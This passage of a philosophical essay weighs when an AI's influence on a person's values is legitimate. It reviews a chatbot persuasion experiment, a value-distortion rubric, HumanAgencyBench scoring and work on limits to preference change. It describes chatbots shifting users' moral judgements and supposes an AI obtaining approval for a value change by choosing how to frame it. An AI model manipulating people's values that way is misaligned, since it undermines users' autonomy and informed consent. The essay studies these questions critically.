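Suppose the AI could take any of a hundred equally weighted actions, only one of which leads the altruist to read the egoist novel. The self who has read it approves, but the other ninety-nine object, so the AI doesn't show it to her. This handles a self-ratifying route better than asking only the converted self. But if only one of the hundred actions would get the father to dinner, his other selves would block that too. The result also depends on which actions are listed and how they are weighted, and someone has to choose both.

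### Recent tests of legitimate change

Existing chatbots raise a version of this problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to make some people's moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient, with a control group. The shifts lasted for 14 days, which suggests they were more than a passing mood. But this doesn't show that the change was illegitimate, since the effects of a good argument might last as long.

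*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes a rubric for deciding whether an AI has distorted someone's values. The rubric excludes helping a person recognise values she already held, correcting a factual mistake when her values then adjust naturally, and "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption". It would allow an AI to correct the father's false beliefs about immigrants. It is less helpful for the egoist novel, because a judge would have to decide whether the reader's new values were "inappropriate".

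*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, is stricter about values. An assistant loses five points for pressing a user to abandon a stated value, and three for subtle tactics, including unsolicited counterarguments. In a separate test, it loses seven points for ignoring a factual error. Under this scoring, an assistant talking to the father should correct his facts but not volunteer an argument against his contempt. That seems a sensible rule for a stranger or a machine, though it would be a poor one for his daughter.

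*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change between occasions. It argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones, so its designers have to understand what caused each change. Someone's later answers deserve more weight if they reflect careful thought about all the information. This condition on the route doesn't require the person's approval, but the altruist's later answers could also follow careful thought about a novel.

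*Constructive Alignment* adds a limit on how far and how fast an AI may change someone's preferences. If the limit applied only to speed, the bookseller could stay within it by waiting long enough between novels, but a limit on total change would also hold back the selfish man. The paper also reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to shape those preferences. In a well-known example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. An AI that needed the nurse's approval might get it by choosing how to describe the change.
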